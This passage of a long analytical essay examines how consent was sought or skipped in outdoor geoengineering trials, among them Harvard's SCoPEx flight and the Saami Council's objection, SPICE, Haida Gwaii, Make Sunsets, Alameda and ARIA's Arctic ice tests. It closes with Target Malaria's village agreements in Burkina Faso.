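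The Saami Council gave a different explanation in its petition, *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard to shut down*, writing that indigenous peoples in the United States had stopped the experiment there. This account came from Tom Goldtooth, head of the Indigenous Environmental Network, who had alerted the Yaqui people near Tucson to an earlier plan for a flight in Arizona. The two explanations may concern different flights, since the Arizona plan dated from around 2017.

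Nobody had decided where the particle flights would take place. Grist thought the American Southwest was likely, while opponents in Sweden feared the flights would happen in Kiruna later the same year.

### The committee and its powers

Harvard had set up an advisory committee for SCoPEx in 2019, chaired by Louise Bedsworth. The committee was to advise the university's vice provost for research and the researchers on whether the experiment should go ahead and under what conditions (DSG, *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report*). An open letter on the website of the HOME Alliance, a campaign against geoengineering, lists other early members, all from American institutions, including an environmental lawyer from Columbia University, a specialist in long-range policy from the RAND Corporation and an environmental scientist from Stanford. Shuchi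 Talati, another member, wrote after the project ended that Harvard had created the committee "a bit too late", when the design was already several years old, and had intended it for a domestic experiment (*Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, 2024).

The committee could only make a recommendation to Harvard, but the team had promised not to fly without its approval, and Grist credited the committee with the final say over the Swedish flight. The launch company, the Swedish Space Corporation, also had a decision to make. In its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021), it called the committee's approval a prerequisite and said that it would then judge for itself whether the flight was legal and ethically appropriate. The committee and the company could therefore each stop the flight, but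 neither had a rule requiring it to ask the Saami.

The committee's framework provided for four kinds of review, covering finances, science and technology, law, and engagement with society, but the committee scheduled only the first three for Kiruna. *SCoPEx Proposed Platform Launch Announcement* (Klimp, 2020) gave 15 February 2021 as the date for completing them. According to Inside Climate News' *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, the researchers and the committee had planned to consult the public once they reached the particle flights. That order was sensible if the duty to ask arises from physical danger. Michael Gerrard, the Columbia lawyer, later admitted that the committee had not foreseen the objections in Sweden.

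### The letter of 24 February 2021

Åsa Larsson Blind, the Saami Council's vice-president, recalled in a C2G interview, *Why did the Saami Council oppose Harvard's SCoPEx experiment?* (2022), that the Council learned of the flight from an email sent by its network of indigenous organisations abroad. Oksanen, in *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), traces the warning to Goldtooth and the ETC Group, which had campaigned against geoengineering for years. Environmental groups wrote to three Swedish ministers on 8 February. The Council sent its own letter to the advisory committee on 24 February, with copies to the launch company and the government. The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, Friends of the Earth Sweden and Greenpeace Sweden also signed the Council's letter.

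In their letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), the signatories first argued that putting particles in the stratosphere risked catastrophe, especially if a programme stopped suddenly, and could undermine efforts to end carbon emissions. A footnote added threats to food and water for billions of people, possible use as a weapon, and a dependence lasting thousands of years. The signatories concluded that there were "no acceptable reasons" to allow SCoPEx in Sweden or anywhere else. The Royal Society also recognises the danger of sudden warming after an abrupt stop, although it writes of programmes lasting many decades or longer, not millennia. All these dangers would come from a full programme, not from flying an empty gondola.

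The signatories argued that nobody could judge the flight separately from the project it served. The team's own account partly supports this, because the team said it had to test its equipment before it could release anything. Any claim about how much a two-kilogram release would do to bring about a programme of millions of tonnes is much more speculative. In their letter to the ministers, which Geoengineering Monitor (2021) published, the environmental groups had said openly that the real danger was a "slippery slope" towards deployment rather than the research itself.

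In the letter of 24 February, the signatories also wrote that, as they understood it, Harvard had reached an agreement with the launch company without applying for permits or talking to the Swedish government, scientists, civil society or the Saami. They were mostly right. The Keutsch Group said it had begun approaching Swedish scientists, and by 7 March the launch company was consulting Swedish authorities and experts, but neither had contacted the Saami.

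The signatories also objected to the committee. Harvard had appointed it, nearly all its members were American, and it included no Swede, no representative of an affected group and no outright critic. The committee partly accepted this criticism. In a later *Membership Update*, it announced two new members with expertise in global governance and public engagement, and invited nominations from poorer countries and marginalised groups.

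The signatories' last complaint was about which questions the researchers should have to answer. Commenting on the committee's draft plan for public engagement, the team had argued that no single project should have to settle whether solar geoengineering is ethical, who should decide on its use, or whether research leads to deployment. Research in other fields does not have to wait for such answers. The signatories replied that this technology carried extraordinary risks, so those questions had to be settled first, in a forum far more representative than the committee. The team was right that a balloon experiment could not settle who should control the planet's temperature, but no other body was going to settle it before the balloon flew.

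If Harvard had written to the Saami Council before choosing Kiruna and had given a Saami representative a seat on the committee, most of the complaints about procedure would have disappeared. The Council would still have rejected the technology, and Larsson Blind has been clear that this objection was the one that mattered. She told C2G that she had not understood the flight to be a threat to the local environment, and "that was not the reason" the Council opposed it. The petition also acknowledged that the test might have little or no effect on its surroundings. The Council opposed the flight because it was part of developing solar geoengineering, which in Larsson Blind's view leaves the causes of climate change alone and treats nature without respect.

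### Did the flight need the Saami people's consent?

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is the international standard for seeking agreement from indigenous peoples before actions that affect them. "Free" means without pressure, "prior" means before anyone approves the project, and "informed" means people know what the project involves and what could go wrong. A people gives this consent as a group, through its own representative institutions, which avoids Hansson's veto problem inside the group. But the problem returns if the whole group can block a project that matters to outsiders.

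The main text on free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is Article 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. It asks states to consult indigenous peoples, in order to obtain their consent, before approving any project that affects their lands, territories or other resources. The declaration is not a treaty, and its readers disagree about how much power it gives indigenous peoples. Cooper's *Sámi Council resistance to a solar radiation management experiment* contrasts two interpretations. The first treats FPIC as a duty to consult, which officials can reduce to handing out information. Cooper's example is the Storheia wind farm in Norway, which went ahead over objections and harmed reindeer herding. The second treats FPIC as transferring part of the decision itself to the indigenous people. Cooper notes that no universal standard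 exists for applying FPIC, which is a particular difficulty when the matter concerns the whole world.

Swedish law did not settle the question either. Naturskyddsföreningen, the nature conservation society that signed the February letter, noted in *Position kring naturresursutnyttjande i Sapmi* (2021) that Sweden's Supreme Court had not expressly ruled on whether free, prior and informed consent was a principle of international law. According to Ekklesia, a Swedish law on consulting the Saami was still not in force when UN experts later criticised a planned mine at Gállok.

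The letter of 24 February does not mention free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Its signatories complained only that there had been no dialogue. The environmental groups had raised FPIC two weeks earlier, and in April a campaign statement, *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight*, called the project a violation of the Saami right to FPIC. Oksanen agrees that Article 32 required consent.

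Whether the flight would have affected the Saami depends on whether it is judged alone or as the first stage of a programme to cool the planet. On its own, it would have landed a gondola somewhere in the north, as the launch company had been doing with other balloons for decades. Land with few inhabitants may still be reindeer pasture, so there was a case for warning local herders, but hardly for seeking the consent of a whole people. As the first stage of a programme, the flight could lead to enormous effects on Saami land, but the possible effects are just as large everywhere else, so the Saami have no better claim to be asked than farmers in Bangladesh. Larsson Blind did not say they had a better claim. She explained that the Council spoke up because the Saami would be among those affected, not because they would be affected more than others.

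The case for FPIC is stronger if effects are defined more broadly. The Sámi Parliament in Finland (2019) requires FPIC for any research that may have an impact on the community. People who believe that humans must not manipulate the sky could reasonably count preparing to do so above their homeland as an impact. But a community could then block research of any size over its land because of its beliefs, including research that its neighbours want. That may well be the purpose of the Finnish rule for studies of Saami culture, but it is less obviously right for research in the stratosphere, which all communities share.

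Harvard had not approached any Saami institution, so nobody had to work out which one could consent on behalf of the people around Kiruna. Sweden has an elected Sámi Parliament, and the Saami Council is a non-governmental organisation that has been active since 1956. In Finland, the Sámi Parliament elects an ethics council that decides on collective consent to research, and the parliament cannot agree to a project that the affected Saami community has refused.

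### From suspension to cancellation

On 31 March 2021 the advisory committee recommended suspending all equipment flights in Sweden until it had carried out "robust and inclusive" public engagement there. It planned to begin by listening to Swedish and indigenous views, and expected the launch to slip to 2022. The same day, the Swedish Space Corporation announced that it would not fly the balloon that summer. It said that scientists were divided over geoengineering and that it had consulted experts, stakeholders and Harvard, according to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). The Harvard Crimson reported that the corporation also said SCoPEx "fits well" with its mission to advance climate research. Campaigners credited pressure from the Saami and environmentalists. Keith more or less agreed, later saying that "if it is Harvard against indigenous peoples,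 we can't proceed".

The research team publicly supported the suspension. *Sweden rejects pioneering test of solar geoengineering tech* (Goering, 2021) reported that Keith nevertheless called the suspension "a setback" and thought the test might move to the United States. Keutsch maintained that neither the equipment test nor the particle release would do physical harm. He shared the worry that research might weaken the will to cut emissions, but still wanted to do the experiments.

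The committee had promised to listen but had not decided what would count as consent. Grist asked whether the project would need approval from some share of the Swedish public, from the government or from the world at large. "We haven't crossed that bridge yet," Gerrard replied. Peter Frumhoff, a climate scientist who had helped choose the committee's members, thought Harvard should give up on Kiruna. The Saami Council had refused, and he considered it disrespectful to ask again.

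The two sides disagreed about what to discuss. The committee offered to discuss the Council's concerns and to consult it about any future flight in the region, but Larsson Blind wanted to discuss geoengineering itself. The climate scientist Daniele Visioni complained in an email discussion, *Petition to shut down the SCoPEx project* (2021), that the team had reached out and the Council "just refused to engage". The Council did decline to discuss the experiment, but it told Grist it was willing to discuss geoengineering in general. In June the Council sent Harvard a second letter, co-signed by 35 other indigenous groups, demanding an end to the whole project.

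Neither the promised engagement in Sweden nor the flight took place. In August 2023 the researchers told the committee that they had suspended work. On 18 March 2024 the committee published its final report, and Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing the experiment. In *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard's account of the decision, Shaw and Stock gave no reason for it and said they expected the flight equipment to be used for research unrelated to geoengineering. The Saami Council's objection plainly helped to stop the flight from Kiruna, but it is much less clear that the objection ended the project three years later.

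### Whether a host may refuse on the world's behalf

One explanation of what went wrong is that the Saami heard about the test from others before Harvard had asked for their consent. A former chair of the project's advisory committee accepts much of this in *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (Legal Planet, 2024). Harvard set up the committee years after the research began, so outsiders saw it as an afterthought, and some accused Harvard of creating it to justify the project. The committee and the researchers were also never sure which of them should lead public engagement.

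Oksanen even suspects that the team kept quiet, hoping the Saami would not notice. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's public announcement of the time and place six months before the flight. Oksanen also cites the committee's promise to consult indigenous leaders as proof that it knew it had a duty to do so, but acknowledges in a footnote that the committee probably added the promise after receiving the letter. Carelessness explains the record better than concealment. The committee was set up for an American experiment, and nobody seems to have reconsidered whom to consult when the flight moved to Sweden.

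Keutsch concluded that he should have sought collaboration earlier. He had hesitated because it seemed pretentious to invite scientists around the world to join an experiment that might not work. A team that asks very early has little to describe, but if it waits until it has a contract and a launch date, people can only accept or refuse. Kyle Whyte, who studies indigenous peoples' role in geoengineering debates, told Inside Climate News that researchers should seek consensus before their ideas are fixed.

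Consulting the Saami Council earlier would probably have produced the same refusal, but with less bitterness and before anyone had signed a contract. Larsson Blind described the Council's reaction as an instinctive response to the idea of solar geoengineering. Oksanen thinks that the failure to consult pushed the Council towards the anti-geoengineering movement, and points to a cloud-brightening experiment on the Great Barrier Reef, where researchers obtained the consent of a local indigenous organisation. But that team was asking for something quite different, because it sprayed seawater to protect a reef the organisation cared about.

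The ETC Group also condemned the Australian experiment and, Oksanen notes, never acknowledged that the indigenous organisation had agreed to it. Some of the Saami Council's allies seem to have cared about FPIC only when consent was refused. The Council itself, however, was open about rejecting the technology on its merits.

The Council's position was reasonable as a refusal to host the test, even though the flight was safe. A town may turn away an arms factory without claiming that the weapons will ever go off there, because it can choose not to take part in making them. The Council also had good reason to object early. Oksanen explains that consultation has often meant telling indigenous peoples what others have already decided, and that their best chance of stopping a project is before its backers have invested in it. Harvard lost one summer's flight to the refusal in 2021. If the Saami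 had waited until a fleet of aircraft was ready, their refusal might have had no effect. Researchers could have eased the fear of objecting too late by setting in advance the conditions under which they would stop, along the lines of Nemet's exit ramp. The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) reached a similar view only at the end, when it advised Harvard to set clear criteria and decision points for any launch and whatever followed it.

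However, the signatories also wanted SCoPEx stopped everywhere, and no further development of the technology without "full, global consensus". Unlike a refusal to host the experiment, a worldwide ban also decides for people who might be willing to host it. Requiring complete consensus extends Hansson's veto to everyone in the world. Oksanen, who is broadly sympathetic to the Council, thinks it may have "overplayed" its hand and could be excluded from later talks on how to govern the technology.

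Larsson Blind later took a more moderate position than the letter. C2G asked her whether people living near a test have a greater right to refuse it when its consequences could be global. She did not claim that they do. She said that those concerned, including indigenous peoples, should take part in the decision through international forums, and that whoever decides must weigh the risks to different people. This position is more workable, but a decision made this way could go against the Saami.

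Keith replied to critics that withholding research could lead to deaths. Millions of people in countries such as Bangladesh face increasingly dangerous heat, and he did not think the risk of slower emission cuts outweighed the help that solar geoengineering might give them. Social scientists have found that people in China, India and the Philippines are more likely than people in richer countries to see solar geoengineering as a possible option. On this view, the Saami Council, a small organisation in northern Europe, delayed knowledge that much of the world might want.

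This argument has some merit, but it gives Harvard too much credit. The Saami are themselves at risk from warming. Winter thaws now leave ice over their reindeer's pastures, so herders have to buy costly fodder. Harvard had not obtained the agreement of anyone in Bangladesh either, and people who say in a survey that they are open to a technology have not authorised an American university to develop it. If the committee was too American to speak for the Saami, it could not speak for Bangladeshis either. The flight would have yielded engineering data about a gondola, so nobody can estimate how much its loss delayed any benefit to people in hot countries.

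The climate scientist Ken Caldeira was more worried about the precedent. He told Inside Climate News that it was very dangerous to start blocking experiments that are themselves benign. Researchers refused by one host can look for another. If every possible host refuses for similar reasons, the experiment is banned worldwide, though no worldwide body approved the ban. But if researchers can keep looking until a host agrees, the most permissive place decides for everyone.

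Keith drew a different lesson, saying that if the team did this again, "we won't be open in the same way". The committee's former chair found this alarming, particularly after officials in Alameda, California, halted a cloud-brightening test in 2024. The former chair fears that researchers will retreat from public view. According to Physics Today, publicly visible experiments have met strong resistance and sometimes been cancelled, while similar work has gone ahead in less visible settings.

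## Other geoengineering trials and how their publics were asked

When Keith talked about being less open next time, he assumed that openness had helped to end SCoPEx. Four other outdoor trials can be used to check that assumption, because their organisers differed widely in how much they told the public beforehand. British scientists announced a balloon test called SPICE in 2011. A company owned by a Haida village spread iron in the Pacific in 2012. An American entrepreneur launched balloons from Mexico in 2022 and then founded a company, Make Sunsets, to sell the cooling. In 2024 researchers sprayed sea salt from a ship in Alameda, California. None of these trials was large enough to cool the planet measurably.

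| Trial | Whom the organisers asked | When | What those people could refuse | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | A review panel and, later, members of the public | Before the flight | The panel could advise against funding; the public could refuse nothing | The lead scientist cancelled it |
| Haida Gwaii iron release | Residents of one village | The year before | Their own money | The release went ahead; Canadian officials investigated |
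| Make Sunsets | Nobody | Never | Nothing | The balloons flew; Mexico announced a ban |
| Alameda | City officials and residents | After spraying had begun | The use of the site | The city council stopped it |

### The Oxford Principles and the SPICE balloon

In 2009 a group of British academics drafted five principles for a parliamentary inquiry into geoengineering. They proposed that governments regulate it as a public good, that the public take part in decisions about it, that researchers disclose their plans and publish their results, that independent bodies assess the effects, and that rules exist before anyone deploys it. Nearly every later expert assessment repeats these Oxford Principles, according to *Solar radiation management* (Jinnah and Dove, 2025).

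Under the principle of public participation, which contains the request for consent that Wong examined, the size of the group that should be asked depends on the technique. Capturing carbon dioxide and burying it inside one country would probably need only local or national agreement, while putting particles in the stratosphere would probably need global agreement. But the principle doesn't make clear whether a small test counts as affecting only the people near it or everyone the finished technology could reach.

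The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project planned to float a tethered helium balloon one kilometre up and pump a few dozen litres of water through a hose to study how the apparatus behaved. The water would have evaporated before it reached the ground. Britain's research councils, which funded the project, would not release the money for the flight until the team passed a staged review. Two of the five criteria covered safety, risk management and legal compliance. The other three required the team to explain the project clearly, think through its possible future uses and effects, and engage with the public and interested groups. A panel of natural and social scientists and one representative of a non-governmental organisation advised the councils, which made the final decision.

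The councils postponed the flight in September 2011 so the team could do more public engagement, and the lead scientist cancelled it the following year. People still dispute why, but one reason was a patent involving a member of the team, and another was the lack of wider rules for geoengineering. The patent changed what people would be agreeing to, even though it did not make the water more dangerous. Someone who would accept a test for the sake of public knowledge might reasonably object if one of the testers could own the delivery system.

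According to Stilgoe's *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (2015), the SPICE researchers first thought of their public as the people close enough to watch the launch. As the controversy spread, they realised that they could not limit it to those people. If research leads inevitably to deployment, as some of the project's critics implied, the relevant public is everyone on Earth.

Other scientists hoped to avoid this problem by setting limits on an experiment's physical effects. Keith and the lawyer Edward Parson proposed banning experiments with a detectable effect on the environment and freely allowing those below a much lower limit. SPICE would easily have been allowed, since everyone agreed it was harmless, but Keith himself thought it misguided. He argued that its only purpose was to make delivering particles a little cheaper, and that cost, unlike the other problems with solar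 geoengineering, did not need solving. He was judging the experiment by its purpose, much as the Saami Council later judged his own.

Stilgoe's alternative is "collective experimentation". Society cannot fully learn what geoengineering does without using it, so he regards research and deployment as parts of one social experiment. He therefore wants the public to help decide what the research is for, which uncertainties matter and who takes part, rather than hear about the consequences of a technology that scientists already treat as inevitable. Researchers would need a social licence to experiment instead of a space protected from outside interference. Stilgoe also asks whether computer modelling should be exempt. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira expected his models to show that geoengineering would work badly, and was surprised when it seemed to work well. That result raised more interest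 in the technology than a trial pumping water through a hose could have.

Stilgoe's idea of collective experimentation explains the trouble over SPICE better than any threshold measured in kilograms. But it is incomplete as a way of reaching decisions because it doesn't say who may refuse or what happens if participants still disagree after discussion. Stilgoe does not want to impose extra rules on researchers from above, but without some power to stop the work, collective experimentation could become just a more thoughtful kind of consultation.

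### A village votes on the ocean

The iron release off Haida Gwaii had the strongest formal consent of the four trials. Haida Gwaii is a group of islands off the west coast of Canada and the home of the Haida people. Russ George, an American businessman, had promoted fertilising the sea with iron to feed plankton, which absorb carbon dioxide and can also feed fish. Residents of the village of Old Massett hoped for more salmon and for income from selling carbon credits, and in 2011 they voted to put about C$2.5 million into the project. In July 2012 a boat spread roughly 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific, about 200 nautical miles west of the islands.

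The vote took place before the release, and the voters had their own money at stake, but it is less clear what they knew. Guujaaw, then president of the Haida Nation, told the *Guardian* that the villagers had voted for what they had been told was a salmon project. He said they would have refused if they had known about the possible harm or the conflict with an international agreement. The village's own leaders defended the project. If Guujaaw was right, the consent was not properly informed even within Old Massett.

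The other problem was that the village had authority over its money but not over the ocean, and a better briefing would not have changed that. Neither other Haida communities nor fishing communities elsewhere on the coast had voted. The case is much like that of the village whose engineered mosquitoes spread downriver, except that here nobody could confidently predict how far the effects would reach. Countries belonging to the London Convention, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, expressed grave concern, and Canadian officials searched the company's offices in 2013. Supporters credited the iron with a large salmon catch that year, but scientists could not establish the link.

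The people of Old Massett were entitled to choose a risky investment. By voting for it, they consented to the financial risk, but their vote was at most one community's contribution to a decision about the sea.

### Asking nobody, and asking too late

In April 2022 Luke Iseman released two balloons in Baja California, Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. He had not asked anyone's permission, and the balloons carried no instruments to detect whether they had reached the stratosphere. His company, Make Sunsets, then offered "cooling credits" for sale. Jinnah and Dove classify the launches as a "commercial deployment stunt". In January 2023, a few weeks after *MIT Technology Review* reported the launches, Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. It objected that Iseman had launched the balloons without notice and without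 the consent of the government or nearby communities.

Mexico's announced ban did little to hinder Make Sunsets, which moved its launches to Nevada. The ban would also cover careful researchers who had never launched anything in Mexico and might have asked for consent first.

The Alameda team was much more careful about science and law. Researchers from the University of Washington, supported by the non-profit SilverLining, sprayed sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum. They were studying marine cloud brightening, in which salt particles would make low clouds reflect more sunlight by forming smaller and more numerous droplets. The test only measured the spray as it drifted over the water. According to Physics Today, the organisers checked that they were complying with the law but began public engagement only after spraying had started and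 the news had come out. Local officials and residents had not known the full scope of the experiment. The city council paused it and then stopped it, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

A council can reasonably ask what a harmless test is preparing for, so objecting to this one did not require an irrational fear of salt. In 2025 E&E News reported that the researchers had also been planning a later test over about 3,900 square miles of ocean. Organisers are hard to trust when they explain their plans only after a newspaper has done so. The spraying was lawful because it had permits, but the permits were not evidence that anyone in Alameda had agreed to host it.

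### How Britain's ARIA asks

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that started work in 2023, is trying to avoid these mistakes. Its £56.8 million climate-cooling programme funds 22 teams. Five of the projects involve outdoor experiments, whose effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. The teams have also pledged to publish their data and let other researchers use any patents for free, which addresses part of what went wrong at SPICE.

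ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* explains that a team planning an experiment approaches landowners and local authorities around several possible sites before choosing one. The team then holds in-person events, works on the design with residents, and publishes independent environmental and legal assessments. Next, an oversight committee reviews the plans and the consultation. Under ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, the agency puts an experiment on hold if local support is insufficient. The committee only advises ARIA's chief executive, who is accountable to Parliament and makes the decision. The chief executive must publish the committee's letter with a reply explaining any disagreement, and committee members may criticise the decision in public.

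This gives residents more influence than they had in Alameda, but no formal veto, because ARIA judges whether their support is sufficient. Publishing the advice makes it awkward for ARIA to ignore the residents.

By late 2026 only one of the five experiments was under way, in the Canadian Arctic. Two companies, Real Ice and Arctic Reflections, pump seawater onto winter sea ice, where it freezes and thickens the ice. They work near two largely Inuit communities in Nunavut, Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq. ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASI)* states that both communities have given free, prior and informed consent (FPIC).

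Real Ice's *Community Engagement and Permitting* describes what this consent consisted of in Cambridge Bay. The company obtained research licences from Nunavut's authorities and a letter of support from the local hunters' and trappers' organisation, whose approval it needs every year. It also met with the mayor, the council, the elders and the wider public. It did not ask the community for one-off written consent, because it sees consent as an ongoing relationship of trust. As evidence of consent, it cites people's continued participation, spoken support, practical help and invitations to local events.

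The hunters' yearly approval gives them a real power to refuse. The other evidence of consent is much weaker. Attendance at a presentation doesn't show consent, since a resident might come to object or for the tea and cake afterwards. Real Ice had also hired local guides and spent more than C$250,000 in the town, mostly in the quiet winter months, so people had reasons to be friendly that had little to do with its work on sea ice. In November 2025, after two seasons there, the company was still working out a formal process for recognising that a community had withdrawn its consent.

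Consultation changed where the experiments took place. In January 2024 Real Ice chose a site after only limited discussion with the hunters, and the site turned out to be too shallow and too close to shore. The hunters helped pick a better one for the following winter. At Qikiqtarjuaq, Arctic Reflections moved its site after elders and hunters warned that the original one would disturb areas where seals give birth.

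The main disagreement was over whether asking two communities was enough. On 9 December, ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) supported the tests, with conditions. It pointed out that the companies' stated missions were to restore or preserve Arctic ice on a far larger scale, which could affect Inuit across the region. It therefore asked ARIA to make its best effort to obtain consent from the Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Inuit in several countries, and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, the national organisation for Inuit in Canada. If that consent had not arrived by the planned start date, ARIA could consider postponing the tests.

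Nine days later ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the funding. He accepted the two communities' consent as sufficient for the experiments and committed ARIA to working towards the larger bodies' consent "over time" (ARIA, 2025). Staff were to do their best to consult both organisations before the work started. Gur also required an independent legal check and told the teams to explain to residents how they would handle dissent. ARIA later disclosed that a Canadian law firm had concluded that the project had all the permits it needed for the 2026 season. The work in Cambridge Bay began in January.

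Gur's decision was reasonable for a quarter of a square kilometre of ice that melts every summer. Requiring consent from every Inuit organisation would have let distant bodies overrule the people who use that ice. But the committee had identified the right question for later, and "over time" sets no date for addressing it. ARIA has no current plans to scale up the experiments, while Real Ice hopes to do so if they succeed. Some residents are already thinking about that stage, and looking ahead to a trial's purpose can lead people to favour it. At a meeting of the hunters' organisation, someone asked how soon the method could be rolled out, because caribou were falling through the thin ice.

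Real Ice's chief executive told Mongabay that the treated ice was 50 centimetres thicker than the surrounding ice at the start of the 2026 melt season (*In the Canadian Arctic, an experiment aims to stabilize thinning sea ice*, 2026). A group of scientists had argued the year before that such schemes were environmentally dangerous and could never work on a useful scale. An Inuit guide who works for the company spoke in favour of the project. The hunters' organisation did not reply to Mongabay's questions before publication, so much of the public evidence that the town consented comes from Real Ice, which needed that consent.

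ARIA has not yet used its procedure in a community that was hostile from the beginning. Real Ice was already working in Cambridge Bay before ARIA funded it, and ARIA has not confirmed a site for any outdoor experiment in Britain. One team hopes to electrically charge a patch of fog in Britain in the winter of 2027, and spraying seawater into the air would not begin before 2028.

There is also no obvious body to take over when a project outgrows its local hosts. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties negotiating over particles in the stratosphere. None produced an agreement on how to govern the particles. Participants playing states exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments.

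### Whether consent rules penalise openness

Shuchi Talati, who served on SCoPEx's advisory committee and now sits on ARIA's, made the claim in Physics Today that less visible experiments fare better. She mainly contrasts ARIA with Stardust Solutions, a start-up that has raised $60 million to develop a reflective particle and sell it to governments. When she wrote in December 2025, Stardust had published no peer-reviewed research, accepted no outside oversight and disclosed nothing about its outdoor activity. It had drawn little public attention until recently. ARIA, which publishes its plans, has faced criticism from prominent scientists and formal requests for information.

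Some of those requests show how openness can lead people to blame an agency for experiments it did not run. In August 2025 a resident of Leigh, near Manchester, reported planes or drones "spraying the sky" and asked which materials ARIA was using. ARIA (2025) replied that it had carried out no experiments there. The following April ARIA (2026) received a similar question about aircraft over North Wales.

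The trials only partly support Talati's claim. The SPICE team announced its plans and never flew its balloon, while the iron and the Mexican balloons were released before most outsiders knew enough to object. But the Alameda organisers also said little beforehand, and they lost their site within weeks of the news. The Arctic test has gone ahead publicly. Secrecy seems to help mainly when an experiment finishes before anyone finds out. A team can launch two balloons in an afternoon, but one that needs to spray from the same ship for months can't rely on going unnoticed.

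Stardust is also hard to compare with SCoPEx because the company has not disclosed what it has done outdoors. Its work may resemble SCoPEx or amount to much less. Evidence that hidden experiments are thriving is bound to be thin, because secrecy conceals it.

Consent rules can still penalise openness, especially when they apply only to people who volunteer for them. ARIA's committee oversees only what ARIA funds. A private company can skip the public meetings, keep its schedule and leave others to deal with the distrust if its work is discovered, as Make Sunsets did in Mexico. Talati warns that hidden research will face a stronger backlash once people discover it. That is probably true, but much of the backlash may fall on other researchers, so each team still has a reason to keep quiet. Even as the field was becoming more public, more than 250 people met behind closed doors in Iceland in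 October 2026 for a summit on intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

Honesty about an experiment's purpose can also provoke opposition. Harvard's researchers called SCoPEx a solar geoengineering experiment, which Talati describes as unprecedented. They might have met far less opposition had they called it a study of stratospheric chemistry, which it also was. Requiring consent based on an experiment's stated purpose therefore gives researchers a reason to describe it vaguely, but a rule based only on physical size would have exempted SPICE.

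Dropping the duty to ask would remove the penalty, but it would also leave people in Alameda's position. A better rule would require everyone who does a given kind of outdoor work to disclose it in advance, whatever they call it, and would punish concealment severely enough that they would rather face a hostile public meeting. A training run for a frontier AI system is easier to hide than a balloon, because it takes place inside a data centre that may look the same whatever the computers are doing. If only the AI companies that announced their runs had to ask for consent, they would have a commercial reason to stop announcing them.

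### What a handful of cases can establish

SRM360's *Field Experiments in SRM* notes that there have been only a few field experiments in solar geoengineering and that public pressure ended some of them. Case reports like these are useful for showing how a procedure breaks down, because they preserve the order of events. In Alameda, for instance, the organisers obtained legal clearance, began spraying and only then approached the public. A single case can also disprove a general rule. Alameda shows that legal compliance does not guarantee acceptance, and Cambridge Bay shows that an openly described experiment can go ahead.

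Case reports cannot show how often consultation fails, because journalists and scholars write about disputes and hardly ever about uneventful meetings. Five public collapses would be a failure rate of 50% if researchers had attempted ten trials, but only 2.5% if they had attempted 200 and the other 195 had gone ahead without controversy.

According to Stilgoe, researchers in France ran thousands of field trials of genetically modified crops in the decade up to 1996 without attracting wider interest. Over the next ten years, the trials became the focus of a national argument about the future of farming, and activists destroyed some of them. An account of only the second decade would wrongly suggest that field trials nearly always cause uproar. But the quiet of the first decade does not prove that the public had consented, since the trials were largely out of public view.

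Even a well-documented case may not show why a trial was stopped. More than a decade after SPICE, people still disagree about how much the patent mattered, and many of the fullest accounts come from people involved in the field. A register of every outdoor trial, including those that nobody opposed, would at least make it possible to count how many met opposition. ARIA has told both Arctic teams to keep journals of their dealings with local people, which may become one of the few detailed records of a trial that went ahead.

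## Target Malaria's village agreements in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, the consortium that hopes to fight malaria with gene-drive mosquitoes, has already published the kind of record that ARIA wants from its Arctic teams. Its researchers spent years seeking the agreement of villages in Burkina Faso, then released genetically modified mosquitoes in two of them, Bana in 2019 and Souroukoudingan in 2025. These mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive. Both villages and the national regulators had agreed to the releases, but the government ended the whole project eleven days after the second one.

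The consortium had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012 through the Research Institute in Health Sciences (IRSS) in Bobo-Dioulasso, with money from the Gates Foundation. It planned to release sterile males first, then fertile males whose offspring are almost all male, and eventually mosquitoes with a gene drive. The first two releases would give scientists, regulators and villagers practice before a release that nobody could reverse, but they would not reduce malaria.

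### Why the village decided, and not each villager

Unanimous consent is hard to obtain in a village the size of Bana, which had about 980 inhabitants in 2012, and someone who objects to a mosquito release cannot opt out of it. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore considers individual consent inappropriate for such releases, unless researchers also collect samples or data from people. It asks for "community authorisation" instead. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) explains that there is no settled view of how a community should give this authorisation.

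Some experts at that workshop, which Target Malaria organised with two African research bodies, also argued that a drug trial acts on particular patients, whereas a release acts on mosquitoes, so everyone nearby is a bystander and not a research subject. This may explain why medical consent forms are a poor fit for releases, but it doesn't reduce the risk to bystanders.

The project kept individual consent for work inside people's homes. To count mosquitoes, technicians laid sheets on bedroom floors, sprayed insecticide and collected the mosquitoes that fell. Two households refused at the beginning, mainly because someone there was allergic to insecticides, and the technicians left them out. The team could respect these refusals because it could count mosquitoes in other houses, but it could not have kept released mosquitoes out of those two homes.

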